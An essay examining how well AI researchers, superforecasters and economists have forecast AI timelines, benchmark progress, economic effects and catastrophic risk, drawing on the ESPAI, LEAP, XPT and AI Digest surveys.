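The average covers all the news that might arrive, weighted by how likely it is. Revisions can still go one way more often than the other, as long as the rarer ones are larger. For example, someone who says 50% now might have a two-in-three chance of later saying 60% and a one-in-three chance of later saying 30%.

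This rule applies to the chance of an event by a fixed year, but not to 50% dates, which can slip for good reasons. If a discovery has a 2.3% chance of arriving each year, its 50% date is always 30 years off and moves back a year for every year without the discovery. So the old joke that human-level AI is always thirty years away, which Alexander calls Platt's Law, doesn't prove that the forecasting was bad. Forecasting is bad when far fewer than half of such events happen by their 50% dates, or when people push back the predicted date of something that has already happened, as they did with poker.

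| Change in the 50% date, in years | 2016 to 2019 | 2016 to 2022 | 2022 to 2023 | 2023 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, new respondents each time | 2 later | 1 earlier | 13 earlier | 5 earlier |
| HLMI, the same 49 people | 14 later | – | – | – |
| Full automation of labour | – | 28 later | 48 earlier | 18 earlier |
| The 32 tasks | – | 3 later (median) | 1 earlier (mean) | – |

ESPAI's HLMI date moved earlier in each new round. If earlier and later moves were equally likely, all three would go in the same direction a quarter of the time, and the first was only one year. The 13-year move between the 2022 and 2023 surveys also looks smaller as a change in probability. In 2022 respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2060, and a smooth curve through the published 2023 figures gives about 60% by the same year.

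Adding more venues to ESPAI in 2023 probably explains little of that change, because respondents from the two original conferences answered much like the rest. Grace and colleagues also tested the change among people who received the fixed-probability questions and found it far too large to be due to chance.

Forecasts looked less stable when the same people were asked for an HLMI date twice. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, recontacted all 352 respondents from 2016. Of these, 84 replied, and 49 gave answers that the team could match to their earlier ones. The combined HLMI date for those 49 moved from 2062 to 2076. With so few people the shift could be chance, but it certainly isn't a sign of settled opinion. The stability came from the new respondents in 2019, whose combined date was 2060, compared with 2058 for the whole 2016 sample by the same method.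 Even that comparison slightly overstates the stability, because the new respondents were dating an easier target (almost all tasks, not every task) and so should have given an earlier year.

Anyone who had projected these trends in 2019 would have expected later dates by 2023, but the dates moved much earlier. The direction of change was no more predictable for the tasks. Between 2016 and 2022 the 50% date moved later for 27 of the 32 tasks, by a median of three years, and in the following year it moved earlier for 21 of them. So the series as a whole doesn't fail the test, although individual answers, such as the one on poker, plainly do.

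The changes after 2022 are harder to judge. The forecast dates for HLMI and for full automation both moved earlier twice in a row. Respondents may absorb news slowly, so that each survey caught them partway through changing their minds, or there may have been two years of surprising news. Two shifts are too few to tell which explanation is right. If slow absorption is the reason, the dates will probably move earlier again in the next survey, and a reader could take some of that movement into account now.

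LEAP may eventually do so, because it keeps surveying the same people. When the Forecasting Research Institute repeated its question about AI's impact by 2040 after nine months, 15% of the 264 panelists had raised their expected level by more than one step on the scale and 11% had lowered it by as much, a difference that could easily be chance. Individual forecasters who publish their reasons are easier to follow. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios of rapid AI progress, moved his median date for AGI from 2032 to 2031, then to 2033 and 2035, within a year. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed* gives his reasons, which include new test scores and corrections to his group's own model.

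### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Forecasts about benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, can be checked soon enough to show how accurate current forecasters are. In late 2025, LEAP's panelists predicted the best score any AI system would reach on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of the problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress, and notes that experts and superforecasters also predicted too low on three earlier benchmarks.

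This miss may be smaller than it looks. A reader pointed out that the set held only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The best earlier models had solved one each, and together they had solved three different problems. With five successes in 15 tries, a system's underlying success rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 58%. The question's rules also count the best result on any set, and the highest of several noisy scores tends to overstate ability. The forecast was still too low, since the question will resolve at 33% or more. But a jump from one problem to five is weak evidence that five years of expected progress happened in a few weeks.

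The panel's forecast of METR's time horizon also looks likely to prove too low. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of the software tasks a system can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a skilled human. The best figure was 1.5 hours when LEAP's eighth wave opened on 20 April 2026, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The median will be too low if any system beats that result by more than 18 minutes before the end of December.

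The experts' longer-term forecast fits badly with their shorter-term one. A rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in about eight months is a doubling roughly every seven months. Yet the median expert gave even odds that the horizon would reach eight hours only by 2030, so the next step of similar size would take three or four years. Superforecasters said 2028. The experts' two median forecasts may come from different people, and some panelists may have had reasons to expect a sharp slowdown. But people may also extend the recent trend for a few months and then assume it slows, and a similar habit would explain the LiveCodeBench answers.

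A more enthusiastic group forecast benchmark results more accurately. AI Digest, a website that follows AI progress, invited its readers and followers to make forecasts about AI in 2025, and 421 people took part. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, describes them as mostly junior. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, and three-quarters put the chance of extremely bad outcomes from it above 10%.

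| What they forecast for the end of 2025 | When asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning engineering (1 = human expert baseline) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairing real software | 55%, later 72% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
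| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The FrontierMath forecast is less impressive than it looks. The first score in the table predates o3, a model that OpenAI announced while the survey was open, and the second includes it. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 275 of the 413 people on the leaderboard answered after the o3 announcement, so they had to predict a rise to about 40% from 24% rather than from 2%.

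The revenue forecast was too low by almost half, partly because the survey's starting figure used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The true total by the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. But many participants also expected revenue to only double or triple in a year, which would have given at most $19 billion even from the right starting point, and it grew 4.8-fold. Participants expected public concern to rise far more than it did, perhaps because they were so concerned themselves.

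They also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were: 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for acting autonomously and 30% for helping to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The forecasts' Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. However, three questions are too few to support a strong conclusion, and the outcome depended on a company's decisions as well as on the technology.

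AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran the survey again for 2026 and closed it on 25 January. It covers benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and how much AI helps people with their work. The questions concern the whole of 2026, so final scores won't be available until the year ends.

### What a missed benchmark implies for HLMI

Expecting too little progress on benchmarks doesn't necessarily mean expecting HLMI too late. Participants who expected HLMI after 2030 forecast 2025 benchmark results about as well as those who expected it sooner. Epoch AI found the later group slightly ahead, by a margin that could be chance. A year of benchmark results therefore gives no reason to prefer either group's HLMI date. This also weakens an argument that the AI Futures Project makes but calls naive, that the world is roughly on track for HLMI in 2030 because the project's forecasters had a median date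 of 2030 and were about right on benchmarks.

This happens because the main disagreement is about what benchmarks mean. Epoch AI contrasts Lifland with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who has argued that AGI is decades away. People can expect test scores to rise quickly and still expect HLMI late if they think high scores are a poor sign of the ability to do a job. For example, RE-Bench is meant to track AI research, but its problems are tidy, with quick feedback and little to do in parallel, whereas a real research project may involve millions of lines of code.

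A respondent in 2023 might have expected HLMI in 24 years, with eight years for machines to master the skills that benchmarks measure and another 16 for the rest, such as capable robots and reliable work over months. If the benchmark skills take half as long as expected, HLMI comes four years earlier. If that surprise is also a reason to halve the other 16 years, HLMI comes 12 years earlier. The size of the correction therefore depends almost entirely on whether fast progress on benchmarks carries over to everything else. It might, if AI systems that are good at coding speed up the research needed for the other parts.

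ESPAI's older tasks are a reason for caution about moving the HLMI date earlier. HLMI requires machines to do every task, so its date depends on the slowest ones, and the tasks that ran late on the 2016 list were mostly games and physical work. Faster progress than expected in coding therefore doesn't make up for slower progress in a task like folding laundry. The revenue figures are better evidence for an earlier date than any test score, because customers pay for work that is useful to them, but they too come almost entirely from tasks a machine can do on a screen.

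## Does technical expertise make someone a good forecaster?

ESPAI's organisers invite people who publish AI research, whether or not they have a track record in forecasting. This assumes that understanding how a technology works helps a person predict how far it will advance and how it will affect the world. Psychologists have tested that assumption in other fields for decades, and since 2025 there has been a test that includes AI.

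### Political experts and simple rules

In the 1980s Philip Tetlock began collecting forecasts from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. Over about two decades they gave him more than 80,000 probabilities, typically for three outcomes, such as a country's defence spending going up, going down or staying about the same. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) he reported that the average expert did little or no better than someone who gave all three outcomes equal chances, and worse than simple rules that extended the recent trend.

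Experts forecasting in their own specialty were no more accurate than experts from other specialties who had followed the subject in the news. Undergraduates given only a short briefing did clearly worse than both groups. How people thought mattered more than specialist knowledge. Those who explained everything with one big theory did worse than those who drew on many ideas and changed their minds easily. The single-theory forecasters did worst on long-range questions in their own specialty, perhaps because knowing more gave them more arguments for the theory they already held.

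AI researchers can fairly object to being compared with pundits. Many of them build the systems whose abilities they are asked to predict, whereas a commentator on Soviet politics did not help run the Soviet Union.

### Where experience can teach and where it can't

Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein offered a way to judge that objection in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Kahneman had studied errors of judgment, and Klein had studied firefighters and nurses who make good decisions in seconds. They agreed that experts' intuitions deserve trust under two conditions. Signs the expert can observe must reliably predict outcomes, and the expert must have had long practice with quick, clear feedback. Chess players and firefighters meet both conditions, while stock pickers and long-range political forecasters don't. Kahneman and Klein added that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, and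 that a professional can be skilled at one part of a job and unskilled at another.

A researcher who predicts next year's score on a benchmark comes closest to meeting the conditions. Scores have tended to rise with computing power and data, and laboratories publish new ones every few weeks. But researchers learn from this feedback only if they make predictions and then check the results. The ESPAI respondents who expected machines to master poker years after a program had done so had evidently not kept up with published results.

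Nobody gets practice at predicting when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive, so a researcher can't learn which present-day signs precede it. The question also covers work outside the researcher's field, and someone who works on language models may know very little about what makes surgery or plumbing difficult.

Economists are the main experts on the labour market, and even they get slow and unclear feedback about it. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier studies of young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of people aged 22–25 in these jobs had fallen by 13% relative to others. Humlum and Vestergaard found similar declines in Denmark, but no strong link with whether a firm had adopted generative AI. Specialists don't yet agree on how AI has already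 affected jobs, so AI researchers have had little chance to learn from those effects.

Forecasters get no feedback on predictions of human extinction, because nobody would be left to score a forecast that came true. The likelihood of extinction also depends on biology, weapons, politics and how governments behave in a crisis, and AI researchers don't necessarily know much about any of these.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

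Between June and October 2022, FRI brought together 169 people for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). One group was made up of superforecasters and the other of experts in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The groups had 80 and 89 members, though published accounts differ on which was larger. Participants answered questions about the near and distant future, and could earn money for accurate forecasts and for explanations that others found persuasive.

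By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. They covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* summarises how each group did. The clearest failures were on AI. The table below shows the probability each group gave to the actual results on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. MATH contains competition problems, MMLU contains multiple-choice questions from dozens of academic subjects, and QuALITY contains questions about long texts.

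| What happened | Chance given by experts | Chance given by superforecasters | Experts' figure ÷ superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-level performance at the Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | 2.5 |

The experts did better than the superforecasters on every row but still underestimated progress. If the benchmark figures are the probabilities forecasters gave to a score at least as high as the actual one, a well-calibrated forecaster would average about 50% over many such questions, because results would fall above and below their median equally often. The experts averaged about 25% and the superforecasters about 10%.

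Experts' forecasts about climate technology were less accurate than superforecasters'. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

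These results suggest that the experts' lead on AI may have come partly from enthusiasm for the technology. In both fields they expected technology to advance faster than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture. People who choose to work on a technology may tend to expect a lot of it, as sceptics of the AI surveys suspect. There are too few questions to separate enthusiasm from knowledge. But hydrogen costs are measurable engineering quantities too, so the technical nature of the AI questions can't by itself explain the experts' lead.

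### Who beat whom across all 38 questions

Across all subjects, the two groups had almost exactly the same accuracy. FRI found that the most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which wasn't a statistically significant difference. If scores follow a bell curve, that is the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles.

A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, about the distance from the 50th percentile to the 3rd. An expert's forecast is therefore better than just anybody's guess. Some combination of knowledge, practice with probabilities and willingness to spend hours on the questions made a large difference, but technical experts were about as accurate as people with a forecasting record.

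Individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple methods, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. Assuming no change is hard to beat on such questions, but it works poorly for the AI benchmarks, where scores rose far above their 2022 level. The simple methods' success across 38 questions is therefore weak evidence of how they would do on AI alone.

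Combining forecasts improved accuracy the most. The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual, which on a bell curve is a move from the 50th percentile to the 84th. This gain was more than five times the gap between the best and worst groups, so an organiser choosing between recruiting a better kind of forecaster and recruiting many more forecasters should probably recruit more. But FRI found only weak evidence that even the median beat a forecast of "no change", and no sign that it beat trend extrapolation.

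These results repeat Tetlock's main findings with different people and subjects. Specialists and well-informed generalists did equally well, less informed people did much worse, and trend extrapolation was hard to beat. The results also show a gain from combining forecasts, which Tetlock's study was not designed to measure.

It is less clear how far the result applies to the AI researchers in ESPAI, because the experts in the tournament were an unusual group. A reader commenting under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gave dropout rates of 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters, and suggested that the experts who stayed through months of debate about existential risk were probably more open to unorthodox ideas than their colleagues. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.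 ESPAI requires far less commitment, so its respondents are more typical researchers, but they also spend much less time on each answer.

### How much four AI questions can show

One can measure the evidence in the AI results by asking how much more probable they were on the experts' figures than on the superforecasters'. If the four results were independent, we would multiply the ratios in the last column of the table:

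2.30 × 3.47 × 2.16 × 3.74 ≈ 65

A reader who began with no opinion about which group was the better guide to AI would then be more than 98% sure that it was the experts. But the four results are far from independent. Language models became much better at reasoning, which raised the scores in mathematics, academic subjects and reading together. If we treat all four results as one surprise, the ratio is between 2.2 and 3.7, depending on which row we use, and the same reader should be only about 68% to 79% sure. The right level of confidence is somewhere between the two estimates, probably closer to the second.

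Newer evidence suggests that the experts' lead was not permanent. In 2022 the superforecasters expected slower progress than the experts did. But by the spring of 2026, the superforecasters in LEAP, whose members are different people, gave earlier dates than its experts for both AGI and eight-hour software tasks. People whose main skill is forecasting may start out behind in a fast-moving field and then catch up as the evidence comes in. It would be a mistake to adjust today's superforecasters' predictions towards faster progress just because those of 2022 were too slow.

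### Accuracy on short questions and beliefs about long ones

FRI had hoped to use participants' accuracy on the short-range questions to judge whose long-range forecasts to believe. In the tournament, the experts gave far higher chances of human extinction by 2100 than the superforecasters did, and either side would have gained some credibility if the more accurate participants had favoured it. But when FRI sorted participants into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions, it found no pattern in their long-range risk estimates. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

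A result like this can exclude a strong link but not a modest one. With 169 participants the margin of error for a correlation near zero is about 0.15 either way, and it is wider if not all of them had scores. Accuracy on 38 questions is also a noisy measure of skill, because many of the questions rise and fall together and luck plays a large part. Noise of this kind shrinks the correlation that researchers can see:

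Observed correlation = true correlation × √(share of the differences in accuracy scores that reflects skill)

If only a quarter of the differences in scores reflected skill, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.15, which is within the margin of error. We therefore can't use the scores so far to decide which side to prefer, and forecasting skill may still matter for judging long-range risk.

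*Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a literature review by Luke Muehlhauser that found no good data on long-range forecasters and so could not establish whether people who forecast well over months can also do so over decades. Short-range forecasts in Tetlock's research extend up to two years. One reader of FRI's announcement noted that two forecasting groups with excellent recent records, Samotsvety and Metaculus, put the risk from AI higher than the average superforecaster does, but admitted that the sample was tiny and the choice of examples might be biased.

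Forecasters disagreed more the further ahead they looked. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that the people most worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for the long range but not for the short range, and overestimated how worried others would be. Four months of discussion, with rewards for good arguments, hardly changed anyone's mind. Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that suits them when a bad score is unlikely to embarrass them, which fits Kahneman and Klein's account of what happens without feedback.

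The pattern can also arise without anyone protecting a favourite belief. Two people can agree about the next three years because the evidence is good, and differ about 2100 because they hold different theories of what very capable machines would do. The format may also have discouraged persuasion. Participants recalled that teammates were mostly anonymous usernames and that replies could take more than a week, and one had spent about 90 minutes on the first forecast for a single question about pandemics. *Improving judgments of existential risk*, a proposal for new forecasting tournaments, describes the underlying problem as a lack of reliable ways to weigh conflicting claims about the long term.

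The next set of XPT questions resolves in 2030 and will test forecasts made about eight years ahead. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, which experts gave a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. The result will favour the experts by 9 to 1 if he has, but it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, or about 1.09 to 1, if he hasn't. We may therefore learn almost nothing about who was right. The same limitation applies to any question about an event that both groups think unlikely.

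### Economists on what capable AI would do

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues, whose team again included Tetlock, surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from industry and 25 from policy research), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. They asked for separate forecasts of AI's progress and its effects on the US economy. The survey took eight hours on average, and only about 3% of the economists and AI experts invited completed it, even though they were offered $100 an hour. The economists who completed it were younger and less cited than those who didn't. Weighting the economists' answers by experience and region changed the results little.

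Participants gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI systems surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks, do years of research in months or days, and control robots that can help in any home or factory. Economists gave this scenario a 14% chance on average, compared with 47.4% for the moderate scenario and 38.6% for the slow one. Every group considered the rapid scenario the least likely. Participants then forecast economic growth and other outcomes, first without assuming any scenario and then assuming each one in turn.

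| Group | Annual US growth, 2045–49 | The same, if AI progress is rapid | Share of adults in the labour force in 2050, if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 55% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 54% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 54.6% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 57.7% |

Even with machines better than people at most tasks, growth is forecast to rise only to around 4%, roughly the rate of the 1950s and 1960s. The economists forecast that labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, would fall from 62% in early 2026 to 55%, a large drop. Karger and colleagues attribute about half of the drop, or some 10 million jobs, to AI and the rest to an ageing population and other trends. No group's median forecast came near the 30% annual growth that some writers have discussed. The economists' most common reason for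 expecting slower growth was that firms take decades to reorganise around a new technology, as they did with electricity and the personal computer.

Karger and colleagues used the answers to test Cunningham's 2025 claim that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how good AI will get. Uncertainty within each economist's own forecast accounted for about 84% of the spread in the economists' growth forecasts for 2030, and disagreement between economists accounted for the other 16%. Nearly all of that disagreement was about growth within a given scenario. Differences over how likely each scenario was contributed only 0.3% of the total spread.

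A rough calculation shows why that number is so small. The economists' median growth forecasts for 2030 were 2.0% in the slow scenario, 2.6% in the moderate one and 3.3% in the rapid one. Weighting them by the average probabilities gives almost exactly the 2.5% that economists forecast without any assumption:

(0.386 × 2.0%) + (0.474 × 2.6%) + (0.140 × 3.3%) ≈ 2.5%

If an AI researcher convinced this average economist that rapid progress was certain, the economist's growth forecast would rise 0.8 points to 3.3%. But among economists who all assumed rapid progress, the middle half of forecasts ran from 2.9% to 4.5%, a wider gap of 1.6 points. Knowing exactly what AI will be able to do in 2030 would resolve less than half of the economists' disagreement.

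The result depends on economists expecting only modest growth from rapid AI progress. Someone who expected rapid progress to bring 10% growth, but used the economists' probabilities for each scenario, would forecast about 3.4% growth overall. If they became sure of rapid progress, they would raise that forecast to 10%, so their main question would be how capable AI will become. Cunningham may therefore be right about the disagreement between economists and the AI industry's boldest forecasters, even though the survey shows he is wrong about the disagreement among economists.

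The analysis may count some disagreements about technology as disagreements about economics, because two people who both assume the rapid-progress scenario may imagine different machines. Participants' written reasons suggest that this happened to a limited degree, mostly because some assumed better software and worse robots than the scenario described. The survey also showed participants charts of past growth, which may have kept their forecasts close to historical rates. On the other hand, LEAP panelists who answered in February 2026 made much the same economic forecasts, even though they thought rapid progress more likely than these participants did.

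### Asking one profession about the whole chain

Forecasts of technological progress can differ greatly between professions. In ESPAI's question about an intelligence explosion, the median AI researcher gave about an even chance to the argument that technological progress would speed up more than tenfold within five years. Economists usually measure technological progress by the growth of total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that extra workers and equipment don't explain, which was about 1% a year in 2025. In the rapid scenario, the median economist expected it to reach 2% by 2030 and 2.5% by 2050, two and a half times the 2025 rate.

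Part of this gap comes from differences in the questions. ESPAI's one-sided argument assumed AI that does nearly all research, which goes further than the rapid scenario. Inventions can also accumulate in laboratories long before they raise productivity. But the professions do seem to disagree about what would happen once such AI exists, and a survey of AI researchers alone would not reveal that.

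Any forecast about AI's consequences depends on several steps, and technical expertise may help with only some of them. Suppose someone wants the chance that AI will put a fifth of office workers out of a job by 2040. Machines must be able to do the work, firms must adopt them, and the displaced workers must fail to find other jobs. An AI researcher might give these steps probabilities of 60%, 80% and 70%, each assuming the earlier steps have happened, which makes the overall chance 34%. An economist who has studied earlier technologies might accept the first estimate but put the other two at 40% and 30%, which makes it 7%. A researcher who is right about the machines could therefore still give a final figure nearly five times the economist's.

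It seems better to ask each profession for the probability of the step it knows about and then multiply the probabilities, as long as everyone has the same event in mind. ESPAI partly does this by telling respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. This keeps the HLMI question closer to what AI researchers know, but the questions about social harms and extinction aren't limited in this way.

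Even after we split the chain, it's unclear who is the expert on how one link affects the next. Economists know how slowly factories took up electricity, but whether AI will spread as slowly depends partly on whether AI systems can install and adapt themselves, which is a question about AI. Economists have also never had feedback on their judgments about an economy in which machines outperform people at most tasks, so by Kahneman and Klein's conditions their intuition about the rapid scenario is no better trained than an AI researcher's. The gap between 3.5% and 5.3% growth in the table is a disagreement between the two professions about conditions neither has observed.

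## What can a survey tell us about the probability of catastrophe?

Forecasts of catastrophe may never be tested, and the best-known figures refer to several different events. Forecasts of when high-level machine intelligence will arrive can be checked as their dates pass. If machines ever outperform people at most tasks, statisticians will also be able to check whether economists or AI experts made the more accurate forecasts of economic growth.

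### Why risk is harder than dates

A global catastrophe of the kind these surveys describe would probably happen once at most, so nobody can check whether forecasts of it are well calibrated, which would require many events. We would also learn very little from years without a catastrophe. Suppose one forecaster gives catastrophe a 10% chance by 2100, another gives it 0.1%, and both spread the risk evenly over the years. Ten years without a catastrophe would favour the lower forecast by only 1.014 to 1. A reader who had found the two equally credible would then give the lower forecast a 50.4% chance of being the better one.

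The track record of extinction forecasts is also biased, because people can only check it if extinction hasn't happened. Whenever they check, the lowest forecast will have scored best.

There is no base rate either, meaning a count of how often the event has happened in similar cases. Forecasters have to choose which past events to compare AI to, and that choice largely determines their estimates. Optimists in the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) point to nuclear power, the population explosion and the Y2K computer bug, where people feared disaster and then dealt with the problem. Worried participants in a 2023 Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) project pointed to the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. None of these precedents involves a machine more intelligent than people.

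People also express small probabilities badly, as the switch from percentages to "1 in X" showed. Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains" (*Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*).

Ordinary scoring does little to expose errors about rare events. If the true chance of an event is 0.1%, a forecaster who says 1% worsens their expected Brier score by only about 0.00008. Saying 60% when the true chance is 50% worsens it by 0.01, more than a hundred times as much. So a forecaster can be ten times too high on a rare event and hardly notice, even with plenty of feedback.

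Rankings of risks are unstable too, even though a habit of inflating small numbers would inflate them all. A reader's comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) compares the superforecasters' medians with guesses by the philosopher Toby Ord. The superforecasters thought nuclear war was about seven times as likely as engineered pathogens to cause extinction by 2100. Ord thought engineered pathogens were thirty times as dangerous as nuclear war. He was estimating existential catastrophe, which includes outcomes short of extinction, but that seems unlikely to explain a disagreement of more than 200-fold. Both ranked AI above the other two risks.

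### What respondents estimated

All versions of ESPAI's extinction question concern "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The general version and the one about losing control of AI have no deadline. In 2023, Grace and colleagues also used a third version that adds "within the next 100 years".

XPT participants estimated the probability of extinction by 2100. In LEAP's ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, panelists instead estimated the probability of an AI-related catastrophe, once assuming slow AI progress up to 2030 and once assuming rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines a catastrophe in that wave as an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

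| Survey | What AI would cause | Deadline | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2023, main version | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | 5% |
| ESPAI 2023, with deadline | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 100 years | 5% |
| ESPAI 2023, loss of control | Extinction or similar disempowerment, through inability to control AI | None | 10% |
| ESPAI 2024, main version | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | 10% |
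| XPT 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | Experts about 3%, superforecasters 0.38% |
| LEAP 2026, if progress is slow | Death of more than 10% of people | 2100 | Experts 2% |
| LEAP 2026, if progress is rapid | Death of more than 10% of people | 2100 | Experts 10% |

For earlier years, the LEAP experts' median is 0.08% by 2030 and 1% by 2050 if progress is slow. If progress is rapid, it is 1% by 2030 and 5% by 2050.

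### Which figures a reader can compare

Extinction would count in all three surveys, unless it took generations, so it should get the lowest estimate. The ESPAI and LEAP events overlap, but neither contains the other. A virus that someone designed with AI and that killed a billion people before humanity recovered would count for LEAP but not for ESPAI. If machines permanently made every important decision while people lived long and comfortable lives, that might count for ESPAI but not for LEAP. A respondent could therefore consistently give either event the higher probability.

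Grace concedes that nobody knows how much of the probability given by ESPAI's respondents belongs to literal extinction. She sees some evidence that the share is low, since several respondents wrote about other outcomes in their comments. One reader of FRI's 2023 project put extinction at perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes from AI in general. If ESPAI's respondents divided their answers the same way, a 5% answer would include a 1% chance of extinction, which is between the estimates of the XPT's experts and its superforecasters. According to Scientific American, headlines in January 2024 reported a 5% chance that AI would wipe out humanity, which treats the whole 5% as extinction.

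The deadline made surprisingly little difference in ESPAI. Respondents asked about only the next 100 years gave a mean of 14.4%, compared with 16.2% with no deadline, and the gap could be due to chance. Researchers may think nearly all the danger lies in the coming century, or they may have barely noticed the deadline and answered based on how dangerous they think AI is in general.

Deadlines are a bigger problem when individuals announce their own estimates. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. The chance of extinction by 2100 would be over 50% if the risk continued at that rate, but no higher than his estimate for 2036 if all the risk fell within the decade. His estimate therefore doesn't support ESPAI's 10%, which covers more outcomes and has no time limit. The summary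 of the L.A. Times article also changed "the next decade" to "this decade", which leaves only about four years.

Summaries of surveys can just as easily omit the conditions attached to a forecast. In LEAP, experts' 10% chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity assumes that AI matches or surpasses the best people across cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, so it is not their overall estimate. A rough overall figure has to weight the scenarios. If we treat the predicted vote shares from LEAP's first wave (23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow) as probabilities, and assume that the risk under moderate progress is between 2% and 10%, the overall chance by 2100 is about 4% to 8%.

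Forecasts of extinction from any cause can also be mistaken for forecasts of extinction from AI. In the XPT, the median expert gave a 6% chance of extinction from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. Karger, FRI's research director, reports this correctly at one point in the interview with Rodriguez but later recalls the same two numbers as forecasts of extinction from AI. Journalists, who know the study less well, are likely to make the same mistake.

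Answers in words don't convert into probabilities. Playtech reports that in the October 2026 Cybernews poll, 30.4% of the 103 researchers thought it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33.3% thought it somewhat plausible. One person could call a 2% risk "somewhat plausible" while another could use the same words for a 40% risk.

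One comparison between surveys does use the same definition. XPT experts gave a 20% chance to a catastrophe from any cause that kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, and superforecasters gave 9%. LEAP's experts gave 15%, assuming rapid AI progress. At face value, LEAP's experts in 2026 were less worried even under that assumption than XPT experts were in 2022 without it. But the XPT recruited specialists in catastrophic risks, while LEAP's panel is broader, and this difference probably explains more of the gap than the events of the four years between the surveys.

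Comparisons within a survey are safer, since the same people answer under the same rules. LEAP's experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by either 2050 or 2100 five times higher if progress is rapid than if it is slow, and the chance by 2030 more than twelve times higher. The median panelist attributes about 30% of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is slow and 67% if it is rapid. These differences don't prove that faster progress would itself cause the extra risk, because a world with rapid progress may differ in other ways, such as fiercer competition between governments. But panelists on both sides argued in their written comments that speed adds to the danger by leaving society less time to adapt.

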